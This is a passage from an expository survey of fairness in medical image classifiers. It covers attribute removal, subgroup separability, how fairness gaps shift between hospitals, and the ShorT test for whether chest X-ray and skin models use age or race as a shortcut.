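The 80/20 benchmark fails this condition. A person with the sign that G uses has a 92% chance of being ill in subgroup A but only a 43% chance in subgroup B, so knowing the subgroup helps predict illness. When half of each subgroup is ill, the chance is 75% in both, so the condition holds.

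*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a medical dataset can break the condition. For each, it gives one example where a model should ignore the difference and one where the model should use it.

| Difference between subgroups | Example to ignore | Example to use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: how common the illness is | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common a skin disease appears to be in each racial group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people |
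| Presentation: how the illness looks | Clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound later, so the illness looks more advanced | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs |
| Annotation: how the illness is labelled | Software extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language | Doctors consider a patient's age when diagnosing osteoporosis from a scan |

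The two examples in each row can produce the same pattern in the data, so the dataset alone cannot show which one applies. *No Fair Lunch* suggests imagining an unbiased clinic where the model might be used and asking whether the difference would still exist there. Answering this question requires medical and ethical knowledge. The remedy also depends on the type of difference. Rebalancing the data may correct a spurious difference in prevalence, but if the labels are inconsistent, doctors may need to relabel the images.

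In their experiments, Jones and colleagues treat every difference they add as one that a model should ignore.

### The futility proof

The proof compares the features a network learns in ordinary training with the features it learns when attribute removal makes them statistically independent of the attribute.

1. Assume that ordinary training keeps all the information in an image that helps to predict the label in the training data, and nothing else.
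2. Attribute removal leaves features that depend only on the disease features. Attribute features vary with the attribute, so using them would bring back the information that the method is supposed to remove.
3. Attribute removal achieves something only if the training data are biased. In unbiased data the attribute features do not help to predict the label, so by the assumption ordinary training ignores them and there is nothing to remove.
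4. Attribute removal costs nothing only if the test data are unbiased. In biased test data, the attribute features help to predict the label, and the method has discarded them.
5. When the training and test data are identically distributed, either both are biased or neither is. Attribute removal therefore cannot achieve something and cost nothing.

The fourth step follows from an identity about mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

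I(label; whole image) = I(label; disease features) + I(label; attribute features | disease features).

The loss from removing the attribute is at least the last term, which is zero only when the data are unbiased. In the 80/20 example, this loss appears as the five-point difference in accuracy between S and G. A test set split at random from the original data would show this loss, but it would not show that G does better than S once the subgroup correlation disappears.

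Full independence from the attribute is a stricter requirement still. The sign is more common in subgroup A, where more people are ill, so even G's predictions reveal something about the subgroup. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that features independent of the attribute always produce demographic parity. They cite a known result that the two subgroups' error rates under any model with demographic parity must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. That difference is 60 points in the 80/20 example, whereas G's error rates add up to 50. Making the features fully independent of the attribute would therefore mean discarding some evidence of the illness itself.

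### How far the result depends on the assumption

The claim about the drawbacks of attribute removal does not depend on what ordinary training learns, because features computed from an image cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. The claim about its benefits does depend on this, because if ordinary training picks up unneeded information about sex, attribute removal could discard it without any loss, even on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

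Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen when a network has too little training data. Removing the attribute might then act as a regularizer, a constraint that helps a network learn from fewer examples. They doubt this effect matters much for large networks trained to convergence on large datasets.

The third step has another weakness. Suppose a sign identified an illness perfectly and the illness was more common in women. Sex would add nothing to the prediction, so the data would count as unbiased, yet features that contained information only about the illness would still partly indicate sex. Parikh and colleagues make the general point that disease features can indicate the subgroup because the illness is more common in it. The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. If features with no information about the attribute could predict the label as well as the whole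 image does, ordinary training that kept only what it needed would not have kept that information either.

Evidence on what networks learn is mixed. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) froze trained networks and retrained only the last layer to predict the attribute. Networks trained on mislabelled data encoded more about the attribute when the images contained more information about it. Networks trained on clean labels showed no significant association, which fits the assumption, but eleven dataset-attribute pairs are a small sample for ruling out an association.

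Parikh and colleagues removed half of the ill women from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and trained networks to detect fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. Another model could predict sex from the networks' features with an AUROC of 0.98. They then removed information about sex separately among ill and well patients, a method that still allows for illness being more common in one sex. The AUROC for sex fell to about 0.6, while the AUROC for each illness fell by only 0.01. The equalized odds gap shrank from 10 points to 2 for fluid and from 9 to 1 for an enlarged heart, but the scores became less well calibrated between the sexes.

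The rate of illness in each sex was the same in the test data as in the training data. Attribute removal can therefore help, with almost no loss of AUROC, when ordinary training falls short of the ideal. Parikh and colleagues still advise against removing all information about the attribute, and recommend keeping only what accurate and fair prediction requires. On Dutch census records, the method that aims at full independence lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the equalized odds gap from 5 points to 31.

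### Adding the bias

Jones and colleagues used five public datasets: CheXpert and MIMIC (chest X-rays), HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs), and PAPILA (photographs of the back of the eye). Some record several attributes, giving eleven dataset-attribute pairs. The task was always to tell patients with any disease from patients with none.

They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set. The changes affected only one subgroup, which was women, non-white patients, patients of 60 and over, or people with darker skin:

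- Presentation: they reduced the sharpness of the images of half the ill patients.
- Prevalence: they deleted half the ill patients.
- Annotation: they relabelled half the ill patients as healthy.

They compared ordinary training with two kinds of attribute removal. One was adversarial training, in which part of the network is trained to predict the attribute from the features while the rest is trained to produce features that make this prediction fail. The other removed the attribute separately within each label. Three training methods, four versions of the data, eleven pairs and five repetitions made 660 training runs.

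### What attribute removal did to accuracy

For the same-distribution test, Jones and colleagues split the original data at random. Attribute removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both subgroups for all eleven pairs. This agrees with the theorem, which predicts no benefit from removal on data that counted as unbiased, as these did. But it tests only part of the theorem, because they did not test training and test data that share the same added bias, where the theorem predicts that removal worsens performance.

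They then trained on each biased version and tested on the original data. Attribute removal helped most when the bias was in presentation, where it raised accuracy in the disadvantaged subgroup if the images clearly showed who belonged to it. It helped little when the bias was in prevalence or annotation. Applying it separately within each label gave the same overall pattern.

*No Fair Lunch* had suggested roughly the reverse. It described attribute removal as a possible remedy for differences in prevalence, and expressed doubt that anything short of better data would correct differences in presentation. The bound cited by Parikh and colleagues partly explains the result for prevalence. When an illness is more common in one subgroup, making the features fully independent of the subgroup also removes evidence of the illness. But removing the subgroup information separately within each label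 avoids that problem, and it did no better in these experiments.

The way Jones and colleagues added the bias may also have affected the results. Only ill patients had blurred images, so during training blur was a clue to illness, and this clue disappeared in the test. A late referral would change an image in more complicated ways.

Adjusting the scores may handle differences in prevalence better than changing the features. In Kina and Petersen's chest-drain experiment, their rescaling outperformed two attribute-removal methods. To apply it, however, the user must know whether each new patient has a drain.

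### How easily the image reveals the subgroup

The strongest pattern in the results concerned subgroup separability, meaning how easily a model can tell from the image which subgroup a person belongs to. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker measured it by training networks to predict the attribute and recording their AUROC:

| Dataset | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (eye) | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
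| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC (chest) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Across the three kinds of added bias, Jones and colleagues found that attribute removal did better relative to ordinary training as separability rose. It helped the disadvantaged subgroup without harming the other when separability was high, but substantially lowered accuracy in both when separability was low. Results on the same-distribution test followed a similar pattern, with the largest losses where separability was lowest. The researchers suggest that when the attribute is hard to extract, its features overlap more with those of the disease, so removing them also damages the disease features.

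Separability also affects how much harm the bias does in the first place. The prediction that fits the training data best is a weighted average over subgroups:

P(label | image) = Σ P(label | image, subgroup) × P(subgroup | image).

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain faint shadow are ill in both subgroups, A and B, but a quarter of the ill people in B are mislabelled as healthy. In B's training data, only 45% of people with the shadow are then labelled ill. If the image reveals the subgroup, a model learns separate rules and classifies people with the shadow as ill in A but healthy in B. If the image does not reveal the subgroup, and the two subgroups are equally common among people with the shadow, the model learns from the combined rate of 52.5% and classifies them all as ill. The correct labels in A then protect people in B from the effect of the wrong labels.

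Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker tested this by mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients in one subgroup. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any pair with a separability below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled subgroup lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other subgroup was mostly unharmed.

But a poorly separable subgroup is not always safe. If enough labels are wrong, the average becomes misleading and performance falls by a similar amount in every subgroup, which a measure of the gap between subgroups cannot detect. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) observed this in mammograms in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. Their networks classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. They compared subgroups defined by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly, with three random subgroups, which it could not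 identify at all. In one subgroup at a time, they mislabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense.

They also varied the labels used to set the threshold, the score above which the network classifies tissue as dense. They set the threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate on a validation set whose labels were either correct or wrong in the same way as the training labels. The test labels were always correct. Without mislabelling, the true-positive rate was 91% to 92% in every subgroup.

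| Mislabelled subgroup | Validation labels | True-positive rate in that subgroup | In the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random third | Correct | 91.0% | 91.2%, 91.2% |
| One random third | Mislabelled | 82.6% | 82.8%, 82.6% |
| Fujifilm scanners (3% of images) | Correct | 75.0% | 90.7%, 91.4% |
| Fujifilm scanners (3% of images) | Mislabelled | 72.8% | 90.4%, 91.0% |
| Hologic scanners (89% of images) | Correct | 89.8% | 93.8%, 94.3% |
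| Hologic scanners (89% of images) | Mislabelled | 51.8% | 84.4%, 82.8% |

With a random third mislabelled in both the training and validation data, the network missed about nine more of every hundred dense images, but the gap between subgroups stayed at 0.2 points. The large drop for Hologic came from the threshold, which had to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 10% because many mislabelled dense images counted as false positives. Correct test labels revealed the damage, but preventing it also required correct validation labels.

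Separability may also help predict when balanced training data are worth collecting. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that the more distinct subgroups were in a pretrained network's features, the more performance on each subgroup depended on its share of the data used for further training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the choice of subgroups could determine whether a method for reducing bias worked at all.

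### The shortage of unbiased test data

Jones and colleagues concede that their preferred test is hard to run outside the laboratory. It requires a biased training set and an unbiased test set for the same task, but researchers rarely know all the biases in real data. Anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead of using attribute removal. This objection is weaker when the unbiased dataset is small, since a few hundred carefully labelled images may be enough to test a network but not to train one.

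Adding bias on purpose avoids the shortage, but the added bias is unlikely to be as complex as real bias. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker also warn that some of the datasets treated as unbiased may already contain missed diagnoses in particular subgroups, in which case a model that reproduced those errors would score well on the test. They ask for future datasets to include patient information and labels from several annotators so that researchers can look for such errors.

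*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) recommends drawing a causal diagram that shows how the attribute, the illness, the image and the label affect one another. The diagram lets other researchers see and challenge the assumption that the test data are unbiased, but it does not prove that assumption. Images from another hospital provide a naturally occurring shift, although they may have biases of their own.

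## Chest X-rays: fairness at one hospital and at the next

Hospitals often use models trained on another hospital's patients, and a fairness score from the original hospital is useful to them only if it also holds for their own patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who had earlier built SubpopBench, tested whether it does in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital and tested them on five datasets from elsewhere.

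| Dataset | Place | Images | "No Finding" | Fluid around the lungs | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
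| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

There is one model for each combination of the four labels in the table, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. The training methods were ordinary training, equal sampling, group-robust training, two kinds of adversarial attribute removal, and averaging a network's weights over the course of training.

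### Why a missed illness is the error that counts

These models would probably serve as screening tools. A false alarm leads to further tests, but a missed illness can delay treatment, so Yang and colleagues compared how often models missed illness in each subgroup. For the three illnesses, this is the false-negative rate (1 − TPR). For "No Finding", a positive prediction means the patient is healthy, so the rate of missed illness is the false-positive rate.

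The gap in missed illness is therefore one of the two differences that make up the equalized odds gap, and it would expose model S. Larger gaps in missed illness usually went with larger gaps in false alarms, though not for every combination of label and attribute.

### Fairness in Boston

Networks trained in the ordinary way missed illness at different rates in different subgroups on all four tasks. The gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was up to 30 percentage points. In a smaller test on eye photographs, the gap between ages 18–40 and 60–80 was 43 points. The gaps on skin photographs were under two points.

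Yang and colleagues also measured how well a second model can predict the sensitive attribute from a network's internal features, which is called attribute encoding. Networks that encoded more about the attribute tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.82 for age gaps in predicting "No Finding", 0.71 for race gaps in predicting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex gaps in predicting collapsed lung. These correlations do not show whether the encoding causes the gaps.

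Methods designed to remove shortcuts did well on the Boston data. When models were trained to detect an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest patients. Group-robust training and adversarial attribute removal closed the gap and kept AUROC similar.

But on "No Finding", the models with the smallest gaps in missed illness tended to have the largest gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Model G shows why the two standards conflict. G gives everyone with the sign the same score, but far more of them are ill in subgroup A than in subgroup B, so no single score can be right for both. The models with smaller gaps in missed illness also had lower F1 scores, which combine the true-positive rate with precision.

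### Fairness elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then ran the Boston models on the outside datasets without retraining them. For every combination of label and attribute, the models' overall AUROC in Boston correlated highly with their overall AUROC on the outside datasets.

Fairness carried over much less reliably. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. In the other eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

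The team merged the five outside datasets for this comparison, and merging can itself create gaps. If one hospital has older patients and poorer images, older patients will seem to fare worse in the merged data even if age makes no difference within any hospital. However, CheXpert is the only outside dataset that records race, so merging cannot explain the −0.50.

When tested at Stanford, a model trained there to recognize "No Finding" wrongly labeled ill men and ill women as healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Yang and colleagues describe the gap at a new hospital more generally as the gap at the original hospital plus the difference in how much the move harms each subgroup. A method that only closes the original gap does not reduce that difference.

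### Why a gap moves when the model does not

The hospitals differ greatly in prevalence, but prevalence alone does not change a fixed model's true-positive rate, so it should not have changed the gap in missed illness.

The illness may look different at the new hospital, for instance because the scanners differ, or different people or software may have labelled the X-rays. The mix of patients within a cell can also change. The ill patients in the "No Finding" task have many different conditions. In the table, about 33% of abnormal X-rays in Boston show fluid around the lungs, compared with 43% at Stanford and 13% in Hanoi. If a model recognizes fluid more easily than other conditions, it will miss a different share of ill patients at each hospital. The gap between men and women will then change if the mix shifts more for one sex than the other.

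The threshold is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the F1 score, separately for each dataset. If they also did this for the outside datasets, as the wording suggests, the models were not entirely fixed, because their thresholds could change between datasets. Precision depends on prevalence, so the best threshold for F1 does too. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill patients in one subgroup and 80% in another at a threshold of 0.5, but 60% and 30% at 0.7. Raising the threshold widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 30 on the same images.

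The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes the Stanford example similarly, attributing the rise in missed illness to a shift in the model's operating point, which is its pair of true-positive and false-positive rates.

Yang and colleagues also rebalanced a test set so that every combination of age and race had the same size and prevalence. Some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "No Finding", but significant gaps remained. This suggests causes other than prevalence. However, the rebalancing also changed each racial group's age distribution, so it did not isolate the effect of prevalence.

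They then looked for statistical differences between the datasets in the labels, the images, and both within each subgroup, and found them in every case. But a subgroup's images will differ between datasets if more of its members are ill in one than in the other. To learn whether anything besides prevalence has changed, one has to compare images of people with the same attribute and label across the datasets.

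### Testing what has changed

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, designed tests that make this comparison. They start from known conditions under which a measure stays the same at a new site:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Error rate for a given image | People with that image are equally likely to be ill at both sites |
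| Demographic parity gap | Each subgroup's images have the same distribution at both sites |
| Equalized odds gap | Each cell's images have the same distribution at both sites |

The tests are conditional independence tests, which check whether a variable still depends on the site once its known causes are held constant. They work as follows:

1. Draw a causal diagram. In the simplest one, age and sex affect both the illness and the image, and the illness affects the image.
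2. Take one variable, such as the image, and list its direct causes, here age, sex and illness.
3. Train a model to tell from these causes which site a patient comes from, and use it to weight the patients so that the causes are equally common at both sites.
4. Compare the weighted averages of the variable at the two sites. An image is too complex to average, so the original model's predictions take its place.
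5. If a difference remains, conclude that the site affects the variable directly.

Schrouff and colleagues tried this on a model that recognizes 26 skin conditions, plus a category for all others, from photographs and patient information. The model was trained on patients from two US states, where the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. The tests detected differences in everything they covered, not only in prevalence, which can widen an accuracy gap by itself. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 categories differed in prevalence among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even between patients with the same diagnosis. For example, among older women with one particular diagnosis, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US data and five in the Colombian data.

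Their second case shows that such a shift can occur within a single hospital. They trained a model to predict which patients would stay more than three days, using 17,641 patients from a Boston hospital's general intensive care units, and tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both settings, but patients aged 45–64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones.

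The researchers then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where the equalized odds gap also rose, from 5 points to 16. The adjustment had corrected a pattern of errors that did not exist in the cardiac units.

The tests need labelled data from the new site, and they can find problems but not rule them out. With few patients, they may miss a real change, so finding no difference is weak evidence that fairness will carry over. The conclusions also depend on the causal diagram, which the researchers have to assume.

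### Choosing a model for an untested hospital

A developer often has no data from the hospital that will use the model. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the original hospital's data. They first discarded models whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to choose a model and compared its fairness gap at the new site with the smallest gap any candidate had there. They did this for 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute.

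The best rule for keeping fairness gaps small at other hospitals was to choose the model whose features predicted the demographic attribute least accurately. This worked better than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial attribute removal led to the smallest gaps at other hospitals. This is consistent with the futility result of Jones and colleagues, which applies only when the test data match the training data.

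The size of the rule's advantage is harder to judge because the paper shows it only in a chart. The text gives a P value of about 10⁻⁹³. A rank test on 42 settings cannot produce so small a value, so the team evidently ran it on the 1,000 random resamples they drew to estimate uncertainty. With that many resamples, even a slight advantage can give a very small P value. The result supports using attribute encoding to choose between models that perform about equally well, but not assuming that a model with little encoding will be fair at the next hospital.

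Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) had reached a less encouraging result in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of 11 training methods on ten medical datasets, for which they trained more than 7,000 models. It includes same-distribution tests and two kinds of shifted test, one between the Boston and Stanford X-rays and the other between brain scans from weaker and stronger MRI machines. No method did significantly better than ordinary training in either setting on overall AUROC, AUROC in the worst subgroup or the gap between subgroups. Some methods ranked above ordinary training in the same-distribution tests but below it in the shifted ones.

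How the model was chosen mattered more. Zong and colleagues compared choosing the model with the best overall AUROC to a rule that protects the worst-off subgroup. The rule discards any model that another model beats in one subgroup without doing worse in any other, then picks the remaining model with the best AUROC in its worst subgroup. With ordinary training, this rule significantly improved the worst subgroup's AUROC without a significant loss overall.

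The benchmark could have missed a modest benefit from the other methods. It ranks them on each dataset and averages the ranks, so a set of 110 brain scans counts as much as one of 370,955 X-rays, and its tests under distribution shift use only two pairs of datasets. The two studies also used different measures. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a method can equalize the rate of missed illness across subgroups at a given threshold without changing any subgroup's AUROC.

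A simpler way to reduce attribute encoding is to distort the images. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training. This requires no attribute labels. It can also be applied to a trained model, by averaging the model's predictions over several distorted copies of each test image. A network trained to recognize Black patients from the distorted X-rays had an AUROC of 0.83, down from 0.95 on the originals. The average AUROC for detecting medical findings fell only from 0.74 to 0.72.

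| Attribute | Fall in AUROC for predicting it | Gap in error rate, original images | Gap in error rate, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 17% | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Age | 16.4% | 20.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Sex | 0.6% | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |

All three gaps shrank, but the uncertainty around each was much larger than the improvement, and the AUROC gaps for age and sex grew slightly. The results also fit poorly with the idea that hiding the attribute helps. Sex remained almost as easy to recognize, yet its gap shrank by the largest proportion, while the gap for race hardly changed. Wang and colleagues may have obtained some of the benefit simply by training on more varied images.

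### What has changed with newer models

Many researchers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from many images. They leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on top. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers this way from nine foundation models. They compared racial groups separately at the Boston and Stanford hospitals, so that differences between hospitals would not be mistaken for differences between groups.

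No classifier had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital, but at one hospital the false-positive rate differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the 117 classifiers, with a median difference of 12 points. At the other, it differed significantly for 54, with a median difference of six points. The groups with the lowest false-positive rates also tended to have the most missed illness. The models ranked patients about equally well within each group but gave some groups higher scores overall, so a single threshold produced different error rates across groups.

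The same pattern appeared in 299 further classifiers, including some built on networks pretrained on racially balanced data and some on an untrained network with random weights. Better pretraining is therefore unlikely to remove these differences. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test this. Separate thresholds would require knowing each patient's race. Some groups were small, with only 552 Hispanic patients in the test data, so the study may have missed modest differences in AUROC.

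The link between encoding and unfairness looks weaker in newer models. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained classifiers on different layers of Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. Classifiers using only early layers encoded race least, with an AUROC of about 0.87 compared with 0.95 for late layers, yet they had some of the largest gaps between subgroups. This makes low encoding a less dependable guide for choosing a model. It does not directly contradict the Boston correlations, because Gupta and colleagues compared a handful of models by AUROC, whereas Yang and colleagues compared many by missed illness.

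Age gaps have persisted. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found gaps between age groups in models that learn from images paired with text, and smaller gaps for sex and race, except among Asian patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied one network with fixed thresholds to several datasets, and patients under 40 had the lowest F1 scores in all of them. F1 falls when illness is rarer. Model G, for example, detects illness equally well in subgroups A and B, but its F1 score is 0.83 in A and 0.55 in B. If the younger patients were less often ill, part of their apparent disadvantage across hospitals may come from the measure.

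Newer models can also have small gaps between groups because they perform poorly for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tested language models that write chest X-ray reports and found that several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps but wrote much worse reports than the best models.

None of these studies repeats the comparison of thousands of models at the hospital where they were trained and at others, but some work on reducing bias now includes testing at a second hospital. *CIPHER* (2026), for example, trains on X-rays from Stanford and tests on X-rays from Boston. It measures fairness by the largest gap in AUROC, the measure on which Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference at either hospital.

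## Age in X-rays and skin photographs: testing whether it is used as a shortcut

The link Yang and colleagues found in Boston between attribute encoding and fairness gaps does not show that their networks used the attribute. Even if a network does use age, this may improve its diagnoses, because age is a real risk factor for many illnesses. Brown and colleagues developed a shortcut test, ShorT, to find out whether a network's encoding of age makes its predictions unfair.

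### Why encoding is not use

The last layer of a network multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. To measure how strongly the network encodes age, researchers train a new last layer to predict age from the same features. The new layer has its own weights, so it may rely on features that the original layer does not use.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed how misleading this measure can be. They took four networks, trained a new last layer on each to recognize a patient's race from Stanford chest X-rays, and obtained these AUROCs:

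| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect illness in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect illness in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to use race to diagnose illness. Race could still be predicted from its features about as well as from those of the networks trained to detect illness. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a network must encode an attribute to use it, but that encoding the attribute does not prove the network uses it.

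Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the use of patient attributes more directly. They removed the linear trace of one attribute at a time from the features of six foundation models, retrained a simple classifier on what remained, and recorded how far its AUROC fell on ten chest X-ray findings. Sex could be predicted from the features with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015, and removing age by 0.012. Removing heart failure lowered it the most, by 0.018, although heart failure was harder to predict from the features than sex or race. How closely an attribute was linked to a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops.

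The classifiers used age, but this did not explain their unfairness. When Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together, overall AUROC fell by 0.026, but the AUROC gaps between age groups and between the sexes stayed the same on average. A test for harmful shortcuts therefore has to measure both whether a classifier uses an attribute and how that use affects fairness.

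### How the shortcut test works

For Brown and colleagues, a shortcut harms fairness without considerably improving performance. Besides judging what is "considerable", the user has to choose a fairness measure that suits the task and decide how poor a model's performance can be before it is no longer worth considering. The test itself works as follows:

1. Take a network that detects one condition, and add a second output that predicts age from the same features.
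2. Train both outputs together. Each output produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the features to reduce that output's error. Multiply the age gradient by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features reveal more about age, zero leaves an ordinary network, and a negative number makes them reveal less.
3. Repeat this for 25 numbers from −0.1 to +0.1, with five random starting points each, which gives 125 networks.
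4. Freeze each network's features, train a new output to predict age from them, and record its average error in years.
5. Measure how unfair each network's predictions are.
6. Discard networks with an AUROC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation (ρ) between age error and unfairness among the rest.

Using the negative numbers amounts to adversarial attribute removal. Its purpose here is to vary the encoding and see how fairness changes, although the test may also produce a fairer network worth using.

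Brown and colleagues fitted one curve to the true-positive rate by age and another to the false-positive rate, which avoids dividing patients into age groups. Their unfairness score is the average steepness of the two curves, a version of the equalized odds gap for a continuous attribute. A score of zero means neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. With a score of 0.04, the odds of a positive prediction for patients with the same label change by about half over a ten-year difference in age. The score can miss a model that does badly for both the youngest and the oldest patients.

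A larger age error means the network encodes age more weakly. If age is a shortcut, networks with larger age errors should be fairer, so ρ should be negative.

### The same X-rays with three age patterns

Brown and colleagues first tested networks that detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays from the NIH hospital in Bethesda. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers then dropped some patients according to their age and label to make two more versions of the data, one with a stronger link between age and fluid and one with no link. In the table, the AUROC and unfairness score come from networks with no added age output.

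| Version of the data | Mean age with / without fluid | AUROC | Unfairness score | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Strengthened link | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

As expected, the correlation was weak in the original data, much stronger when the age difference grew to 11 years, and not significant when the ages matched.

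Networks trained on the strengthened data had the highest AUROC and by far the worst fairness. Their test data contained the same strengthened link, so using the shortcut raised their AUROC. Brown and colleagues found that these networks performed worse on test data from the other two versions. Reducing the age encoding roughly halved their unfairness with only a slight loss of AUROC, while balancing the training data nearly eliminated unfairness with no loss of AUROC.

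The results on the original data are less clear. Networks that encoded less about age were slightly fairer, but they also performed worse overall. Brown and colleagues count this as shortcut learning because the correlation between age encoding and fairness was significant. However, their definition also has a condition on performance, which enters the calculation only through a cutoff of 0.8 that they call arbitrary. Someone still has to judge whether the lost performance was considerable. That requires test data resembling the patients for whom the model is intended, since a gain like the one on the strengthened data can disappear on other data.

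Hiding age does not always make a network fairer. When the task was to detect any abnormality in the original X-rays, networks that encoded more about age were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the networks made too little use of age. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung fails to inflate, the original data showed no correlation between how much a network encoded about age and how fair it was. When the link between age and the diagnosis was strengthened in the data, networks for both tasks showed clear signs of using age as a shortcut.

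### Enlarged hearts and acne

The clearest example of a shortcut is the use of race in detecting enlarged hearts. In the Stanford data, 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients were labeled as having an enlarged heart. Brown and colleagues used AUROC to measure how strongly networks encoded race. Higher values mean stronger encoding, so a shortcut would make ρ positive here, and it was 0.469. Some networks that encoded race less were fairer than the original network and performed just as well. Using race therefore harmed fairness without improving performance, which fits both parts of the definition.

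For acne, all the warning signs of a shortcut were present, but there was no clear evidence of one. Brown and colleagues used a model that sorts skin photographs into 26 conditions and an "other" category. In its training data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions, a much larger difference than in the strengthened X-ray data. Predicting age from the model's features gave an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 7.3 for a network trained to predict age and 13.3 for always guessing the mean. The model's unfairness score was between 0.058 and 0.076, also worse than on the strengthened X-rays, and it missed acne more often in older patients.

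But changing how much the network encoded age had no significant effect on fairness (ρ = −0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of unfairness, and they list differences in presentation, labelling and image quality as other possible causes. If acne looks different in older skin, adding photographs of older patients with acne would help more than hiding age from the network.

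### When encoding predicts unfairness

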